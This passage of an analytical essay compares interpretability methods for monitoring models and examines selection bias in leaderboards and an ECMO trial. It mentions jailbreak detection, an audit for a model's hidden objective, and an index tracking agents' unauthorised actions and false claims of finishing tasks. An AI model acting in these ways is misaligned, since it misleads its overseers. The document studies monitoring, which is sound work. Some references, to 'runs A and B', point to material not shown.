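To monitor a model that reasons internally, developers need tools for reading its internal activity. From 2023, many safety researchers focused on one such tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to break that activity into concepts people can understand. In 2025, three research teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually did better. The extra work on sparse autoencoders, the favoured option, had therefore not been enough to make them look better than the alternatives.

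### How the two methods work

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that single neurons, which each compute one number, are not a natural unit for human understanding, though they are an obvious thing to study when interpreting activations. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that unrelated concepts share them.

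A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts again:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries researchers call features. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. The second step tries to rebuild $x$ from the features that remain. Training minimises

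$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where the first term is the rebuilding error, $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises that number. One autoencoder in the 2025 tests has about 131,000 features, of which an average of 114 are active at once.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without specifying which concepts its features should represent. After training, they usually have a language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it. They hoped to use the features to help detect deception, explain mysterious failures, and steer a model by turning a feature up or down.

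A linear probe is much simpler. A researcher collects examples with and without a concept, such as harmful requests and harmless ones, and fits one weight to each activation:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Fitting a probe to all of a model's activations takes little computing power, but the researcher must already know which concept to look for and have labelled examples of it. Autoencoders can also be used for detection, by fitting the probe to a handful of relevant features instead. Many researchers expected such a probe to work better in new situations, because it would rely on meaningful concepts rather than accidents of the training data.

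### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two Google models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. It used 500 concepts per layer, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts containing the concept. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, the method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

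| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

With automatic labels, the autoencoder trailed the probe by 0.245 in detection. Choosing its feature with the probe's training examples closed 0.222 of that gap, so about nine-tenths of the autoencoder's apparent weakness came from the labels rather than the features. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly responsible for the results. The task was also fairly easy, since a program that only counted words did almost as well as the best methods.

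Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, so the labels do not explain the steering result. The linear probe steered even worse than the autoencoder, so it is a strong alternative only for detection.

Wu and colleagues used ten concepts to tune every method that needed training. They chose the probe's settings only by how well it detected concepts, which may have hurt its steering. They took the autoencoders ready-made from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and tuned only the strength of steering. The developers had already put a great deal of work into the autoencoders, but these received less work than the probe did for this task.

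In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later did some of that work for the autoencoders. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA's score, though prompting remained better. This is good evidence that AxBench had underestimated the autoencoders, but weaker evidence that they equal LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the 2025 paper without tuning LoRA again. They also kept only the 50 best matches, whereas LoRA's score covers AxBench's original concepts.

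### Detection with scarce, noisy or unfamiliar data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which autoencoders should have an advantage. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested detectors under ordinary conditions and also with few training examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, with wrong labels, and on texts unlike the training data.

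Where possible, the study simulated a practitioner who has several methods available, picks whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to a separate test set. If autoencoders are useful, adding them to the available methods should raise the test score. In ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Autoencoders brought no overall improvement in the harder conditions either.

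A feature's label can be plausible but misleading. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it responded to the English words more than to the idea.

The baselines were strong. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier for them, with ten settings each, but only one kind for the autoencoders. The autoencoders also had a small advantage, because the researchers chose which of the many available versions to include by their average test scores.

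The most instructive result came from improving the autoencoder and the baseline in turn. At first, every detector used only the last token of a text. The researchers then let the autoencoder use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and finally gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text too.

| Autoencoder reads | Baseline reads | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
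| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

A team that stopped at the second row would have reported a ninefold increase in wins, but more than half of those wins disappeared once researchers put similar effort into the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset. They used the highest value across the text for both autoencoder features and the baseline's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works well for features but badly for raw activations. Using identical settings for both methods can therefore produce a weak baseline, as it can when comparing optimizers.

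In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they wanted the autoencoders to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished when they looked hard for a better baseline. Their experience suggests that self-fulfilling selection depends partly on when people stop working on the alternative, since a team that likes its early result has little reason to keep working on the alternative.

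They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better on this task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the work during that period had aimed at other goals, such as rebuilding activations more accurately.

### DeepMind's test of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task with a direct use in safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

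The linear probe scored a nearly perfect 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features could fit the training data but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the probe did, the opposite of what the team had expected.

The team suspected that the autoencoders had been trained on too few real conversations, so it then trained new ones on chat data, fine-tuned the old ones, and tried several variations of the fine-tuning. This closed only about half the gap to the probe. The team had also searched for the best layer and position for its detectors, but the probe needed no comparable extra training. Since the autoencoders still did worse after this additional effort, neglect is unlikely to explain the result. However, the probe scored 0.999, which left little room for the autoencoders to do better.

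After these experiments, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It also cited negative findings from other groups, including Wu's and Kantamneni's, and did not consider its own results sufficient reason by themselves. It speculated that interpretability researchers were "over-invested" in the method, though it expected to keep using autoencoders for some purposes.

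The three tests are not fully independent. All used Gemma 2 models and mainly Gemma Scope autoencoders, and two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on Kantamneni's study. A weakness specific to Gemma Scope could have affected all three, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with different autoencoders.

A decision to work less on a method can also be self-fulfilling. If most researchers stop working on sparse autoencoders, the method will improve slowly, which can seem to justify their decision. Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell whether a flaw is fundamental or fixable.

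### Known and unknown concepts

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests measured the wrong thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially good at revealing unknown ones. For example, a linear probe for harmful intent is useful only to someone who already thinks to look for it.

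In DeepMind's experiment, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked its data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, since a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The autoencoders therefore helped produce the linear probe's near-perfect score.

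Kantamneni's team made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that responded to punctuation revealed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most to punctuation too. This shows that a probe can expose the flaw, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would give the probe to people who had not seen the autoencoder's result.

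Auditing is a more realistic test of discovery. In a 2025 exercise, teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Smith and colleagues mention that autoencoders might be useful in auditing as one of the few encouraging signs for them. A team that finds a hidden objective with an autoencoder shows that the tool can help. To measure how much it helps, the organisers would need comparable teams with the same access and time but no autoencoder.

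Autoencoders may also miss many of a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Results may differ for real models, but an auditor who finds nothing suspicious among an autoencoder's features should not conclude that the model has no suspicious features.

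### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several research teams went back to using neurons, which autoencoders had displaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Arora and Wu, who led the work, had also led AxBench.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on how easily people could interpret them, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job, if each neuron's positive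 and negative activity are counted separately. The figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so they do not measure how much neurons have changed.

Like run B, neurons did badly in an early test, and most researchers moved on. Cammarata blames much of that early score on researchers' weak tools and on flaws in the models they studied. In one old image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged, at least 99% were.

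*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

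It is less clear whether this makes whole models easy to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that one model performed almost as well with only a small share of its neurons active. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Following a large model's computation would therefore still mean reading a great many neurons.

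Neurons have not beaten linear probes at detection either. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons do steer models about as well as trained methods. They also help an auditor find hidden behaviours, so they are now a rival to autoencoders in discovery, and they need no training.

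Comparisons between neurons and autoencoders could easily repeat the old mistake of unequal effort, this time in favour of neurons. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose some of their neurons, whereas most of the autoencoder labels in AxBench came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far weaker models. If neurons with 2026 labels beat autoencoders with 2024 labels, the better labels might explain the whole difference. An equal-effort comparison would use the same agent to label both, and would include autoencoders trained using what researchers have learned since Gemma Scope.

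## Public leaderboards: private variants and equal preparation

The researchers who compared probes with autoencoders could choose how much work to put into each, but the organiser of a public leaderboard usually receives finished models and ranks them without knowing how much work went into each. A developer can raise its rank by submitting many versions and publishing the best, or by training a model for the kind of test the leaderboard uses. Researchers have estimated how much developers gain from submitting many versions to Chatbot Arena, the best-known chatbot leaderboard. Another group has largely removed the effect of test-specific training on standard question sets by giving every model the same training before testing it.

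### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Plain win rates would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, on the scale used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Shared opponents make it possible to compare two models that were never paired.

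More votes make a score more precise. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. This is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires before it lists a model, and about 6 points at 3,000 votes.

### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once under code names, seeing the scores privately and publishing only the version they preferred. Of the variants tested from January to March 2025, the team attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for images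 was included. The team found no variants from academic laboratories.

Anthropic also tests a series of Claude snapshots before a release, but mainly to find faults to repair. On Arena, the private scores also predict the public rank, so a company has a reason to release whichever variant scores highest there. The Meta variant on the leaderboard was not the model that people could download. Arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the downloadable version separately.

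To measure how much a second attempt helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. This is correct, because with a standard error of 11 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores exploits that noise, knowingly or not.

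### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a company submits $N$ equally good variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in expectation. The gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$ and an expected size of $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher score is expected to be too high by

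$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56s$$

For any number of variants, the expected excess is

$$s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $x$.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each ($s$ = 11) | With 3,000 votes each ($s$ = 6.3) |
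|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56$s$ | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85$s$ | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0$s$ | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25$s$ | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of, for example, three private variants at a time. For a company that now tests 27, that limit would cut the excess by more than half but would not remove it.

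Confidence intervals do not protect readers from this error. A 95% interval extends about 2$s$ on either side of a score, and the best of 27 equal variants is expected to be about 2$s$ too high. The true score would therefore lie below the interval about half the time ($1 - 0.975^{27}$), instead of the usual 2.5%. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, but it calculates the range from these intervals, so a score inflated by selection would distort the range too.

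Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and reported much larger gains, of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, so LMArena's estimate of the luck seems about right. But the simulated variants also differed in true quality, and part of the simulated gain came from finding a better model.

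### What fresh votes remove

Errors in new votes on the winning variant are as likely to lower its score as to raise it, so a score based only on votes cast after the choice has no winner's curse. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess in the score shrinks gradually. For the best of 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, it would fall from 22 points to about 7 after 2,000 new votes.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena said that when a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, are broader but less specific. Under them, the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release is preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately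 and withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result, which would have shown readers how many attempts a company made before getting a score. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats private variants and fresh votes the same way.

Fresh votes do not remove real improvements. Suppose the 27 variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise. The best score would then be about 31 points above the variants' average. On average, half of that lead would be luck, and half would be real because the company had found one of its better variants. Fresh votes would remove the luck and leave a lead of about 16 points. A rival that submitted one variant at random from an equally good set would rank lower. The winner's lead would be real but would not be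 evidence that the company's training method was better. Comparing the methods would also require the score of the variant the rival would have found with 27 attempts.

### Early leaders and Arena's data

Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies, which can use them for further tuning. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying the proportion of Arena data. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge.

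| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell slightly. All three versions received the same amount of training, so the gain came from how closely the training resembled the test. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the result does not measure the gain on Arena itself. That objection casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on its direction. Also, 7.3% of the Arena prompts the researchers collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

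An early lead can bring in more of this data. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. More votes mean more conversations to learn from, which can help the company's next model to lead. This resembles the Matthew effect that Merton described among scientists. Arena adjusts its scores so that uneven sampling does not bias them, but this does not even out what companies learn from the data. It is unknown how much they train on it.

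### The same training before the test

Developers can also prepare their models for a test without seeing its questions. For example, they may add multiple-choice exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that does best on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it cheating, and they think a ban would be unenforceable, so they propose giving every model more of this training instead.

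They studied 56 base models, which have had no post-training. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare those trained before and after November 2023, the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point where models start to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal training compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

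The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests.

This could have had another explanation, such as a training recipe that happened to suit older models. The researchers checked that their settings did not favour older models. They also recreated the advantage on purpose by giving copies of the older models extra task training. They compared these copies with the originals, then trained both groups on the task.

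| Comparison | MMLU gap before equal training | MMLU gap after | GSM8K gap before | GSM8K gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra task training against the same models without it | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The second row is particularly useful because the researchers knew that the groups differed only in extra work. Equal training removed nearly all of the advantage that this work had created.

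Equal training works because the returns on task training diminish quickly. Afterwards, a model that had already done many exercises has still done more than one that started with none, but the extra exercises make little difference. If the skill kept improving steadily with practice, the better-prepared model would stay ahead.

Models trained with more compute still scored higher after the equal training, so the training had not simply brought every model to the same ceiling and erased real differences in quality. The fitted equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation on MMLU after the equal training, up from 94.3% before.

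MMLU questions normally list four answers, and the model picks one. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not seem to know much more. Their gain on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, since solving school mathematics problems is useful in itself. Comparisons at equal training compute also leave out improvements in running costs. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar compute in training but costs much more to run.

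### How far the rankings came to agree

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, equal preparation should make them more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, on that benchmark's own training questions. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the version that scored best on a separate set of questions.

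They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Agreement alone does not prove that the new rankings are right, because the shared training method could have produced the same order each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text before the extra training. For base models, that ranking agreed well with the later benchmark results ($\tau$ = 0.78), which suggests that the training revealed differences that already existed. For models already trained to follow instructions, the agreement was much weaker ($\tau$ =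 0.51), so the evidence is less clear for the kind of model most people use.

The method requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that doesn't need them and also makes the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely. A harder obstacle is that some companies do not easily let outsiders train their models. Zhang's models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier systems.

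Equal preparation could also discourage developers from training for the test instead of improving the model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game in which each developer weighs the benefit of a higher rank against the cost of test-specific training. They prove that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it trains for the test. Under certain conditions, preparing every model equally produces a single stable outcome, in which models rank by underlying quality and no developer does extra preparation.

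The organiser gives every model the same training, which produces the easy early gains, so improving a model further takes far more training. In the paper's example, after 3,000 steps of equal training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps for its model to overtake the one ranked above it. The example used five models from one family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The ranking of two rival models of nearly equal quality would probably be much easier to change.

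### Potential and the released model

Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's potential, and they recommend reporting it alongside ordinary scores. Potential matters to companies that will adapt a model to their own work, and these companies are the audience for LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses the method. Potential matters less to chatbot users, because they use the model as its developer prepared it.

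Potential is the more useful measure for self-fulfilling selection, because comparing two models after the same preparation estimates $Y_A(h) - Y_B(h)$, the first bracket in the equation for runs A and B. The estimate covers only the kind of work that the organiser supplies. For example, equal training on multiple-choice questions cannot correct for years of unequal work on architecture or software.

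### Identical safety training

A developer could apply the same idea to safety by giving every candidate run identical safety training and then testing them all. That would be an equal-effort comparison, at least for safety training.

The method would need to change significantly for safety testing, however. Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions very similar to the test because they wanted every model to be equally familiar with it. Doing the same in safety testing would mean training against the test, so the common programme would have to differ from the test, as Anthropic's repairs are meant to do. But the more the training differs from the test, the less it may do to cancel the advantage of a model that has already practised for the test.

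We also don't know whether the returns on safety training diminish as quickly as those on multiple-choice practice. If they diminish more slowly, a run that started with more safety work would stay ahead after the common programme. Starting the programme from snapshots taken before any safety training would avoid much of this problem. Even then, one programme might suit one candidate better, just as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S each came out ahead on the standard images with its own training recipe.

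Equal safety training could also help to interpret an existing result. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios and found a general alignment factor, meaning that models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others. The factor might reflect something about the models themselves, or it might reflect effort, since a developer that works hard on honesty probably works hard on other kinds of safety too. If the factor largely disappeared after every model received the same safety training, effort would be the more likely explanation. On capability benchmarks, the largest common factor instead grew after equal training, from 70% to 86% of the variation in scores.

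Public safety rankings currently measure models as released. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which its *Product Changelog* describes as tracking unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task, all in real use. This helps someone decide which agent to trust with an email account, but such rankings do not measure how much safety work went into each model.

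## A medical trial that favoured the promising treatment

A leaderboard organiser can give every model the same training because ranking low does a model no harm. Doctors find it harder to justify splitting dying patients equally between treatments. In the early 1980s, a team at the University of Michigan instead ran a trial that steered newborn babies towards whichever treatment was succeeding. The favoured treatment later proved to be better, but the trial was weak evidence for this because only one baby received the alternative.

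The treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). A machine drains blood from the baby, adds oxygen through a membrane and pumps the blood back, which lets failing lungs rest. Conventional care relied on a ventilator and drugs.

### Drawing treatments from an urn

In earlier tests without a comparison group, 28 of 40 dying newborns who weighed over 2 kilograms had survived with ECMO. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies. They chose a rule called "randomized play-the-winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn.

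The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each baby, the researchers draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add a ball for the other one. A death under conventional care raises the next baby's odds of getting ECMO just as much as a survival with ECMO does.

| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment given | Outcome |
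|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 1 | 80% to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | No draw | 100% | ECMO | Both survived |

The researchers had decided in advance to stop drawing once they had added ten balls of one kind, and to use only the better treatment from then on. They reached that point after the tenth baby. In total, 11 babies received ECMO and survived to leave hospital, and the one baby given conventional care died. Three of the 11 died later, one after a brain haemorrhage during treatment. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival".

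### Why one baby was not enough

Only one baby received conventional care, so the survival rate for that treatment could only be 0% or 100%. That baby was also the most severely ill in the trial, according to *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989). Even if the doctors had chosen the baby at random, and one of the 12 was going to die under either treatment, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance of that baby receiving conventional care. The design also required one treatment to be selected as the winner, so ECMO would have been selected half the time if the two had been equally good.

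Most of the evidence for ECMO came from a comparison with earlier patients. Before doctors at the Michigan hospital began using ECMO, more than 90% of babies this ill had died there. Even if conventional care saved 20% of them, the chance of 11 babies in a row surviving would be about 1 in 50 million. This is a strong argument if the old death rate still applied, but the Michigan team did not publish the records behind that rate. Conventional care was also improving. At about the same time, another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition had survived with a modified form of ventilation. Those babies may have been less ill, but the report raised the possibility that ECMO had been compared with a form of conventional care that needed more work.

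Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls. Suppose ECMO always saved babies and conventional care never did, so that every baby added an ECMO ball to the urn. Starting with one pair, there would be a 36% chance that at most one of the first ten babies received conventional care. Starting with three pairs would have reduced this to 13%.

### The trials that followed

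Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals did not think the Michigan results justified routine use of ECMO, which is invasive and can cause bleeding in the brain. In 1986 they began a trial that gave each treatment to equal numbers of babies until four babies in one group had died, after which every baby would receive the other treatment. Four of the first 10 babies given conventional care died, and none of the first 9 given ECMO did. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 survived.

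The conventional group did much better than the researchers had expected. They had searched the hospitals' records for babies at high risk and found a group of 13, of whom 11 had died. In the trial, 6 of the 10 babies given the conventional treatment survived. Ware says the difference could be chance, but acknowledges that the search introduced a bias, because the team had looked for subgroups with high mortality. This is the winner's curse in reverse, since picking the group with the worst record tends to make the old treatment look worse than it is.

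The second trial was also inconclusive. The result for the 19 randomised babies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the 20 later babies had no comparison group treated at the same time. An ordinary trial with 10 babies in each group would have had enough statistical power to detect the large difference Ware's team expected. The team had rejected that design because eight or more babies might have died under conventional care.

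A much larger British trial, the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), settled the question. It enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals. Doctors sent half of them to a specialist centre for possible ECMO, and 84% of that group received it. The steering committee stopped recruitment early because ECMO's advantage was already clear.

| Trial | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional care |
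|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Harvard, 1989 | 28 of 29 | 6 of 10 |
| Britain, 1996 | 63 of 93 (68%) | 38 of 92 (41%) |

The death rate was 32% in the ECMO group and 59% in the conventional group, or about one extra survivor for every four babies sent for ECMO. Doctors had also worried that the survivors might be severely disabled. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2001), a follow-up, found better survival and a favourable outcome at age four.

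The Michigan team had therefore backed the better treatment on weak evidence. A developer who promotes run A after one noisy test may also have picked the better run. But the Michigan results were a very poor guide to how much better ECMO was. The difference in survival was 100 percentage points in the Michigan trial and 26 in the British one. The patients were not the same, but even if conventional care could have saved 41% of the Michigan babies, the one baby who received it would still have had a 59% chance of dying.

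Macrae and Field (2016) say in *Our study 20 years on* that American hospitals adopted ECMO quickly, but that the poor quality of the two American trials slowed its spread elsewhere. Some babies may have gone without a better treatment because the doctors who believed in it had not shown convincingly that it worked.

### Bad luck that never evens out

Shifting patients towards the treatment that is ahead can also bias the average result for each treatment. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if options with higher averages are more likely to be tested again, each option's average will tend to be too low. Further tests bring a lucky early average back down towards the truth, but an option with an unlucky start is tested less, so its average often stays too low.

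Further testing of a winner corrects the winner's curse, but a loser's bad luck remains in the record if nobody tests the loser again.

Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients. One patient receives it. The next patient has a 90% chance of receiving it if it worked for the first, and a 10% chance if it failed. The table lists every possible outcome, with the plain average and a weighted estimate that corrects the bias.

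| First patient | Second patient | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 22.5% | 100% | 106% |
| Success | Failure | 22.5% | 50% | 50% |
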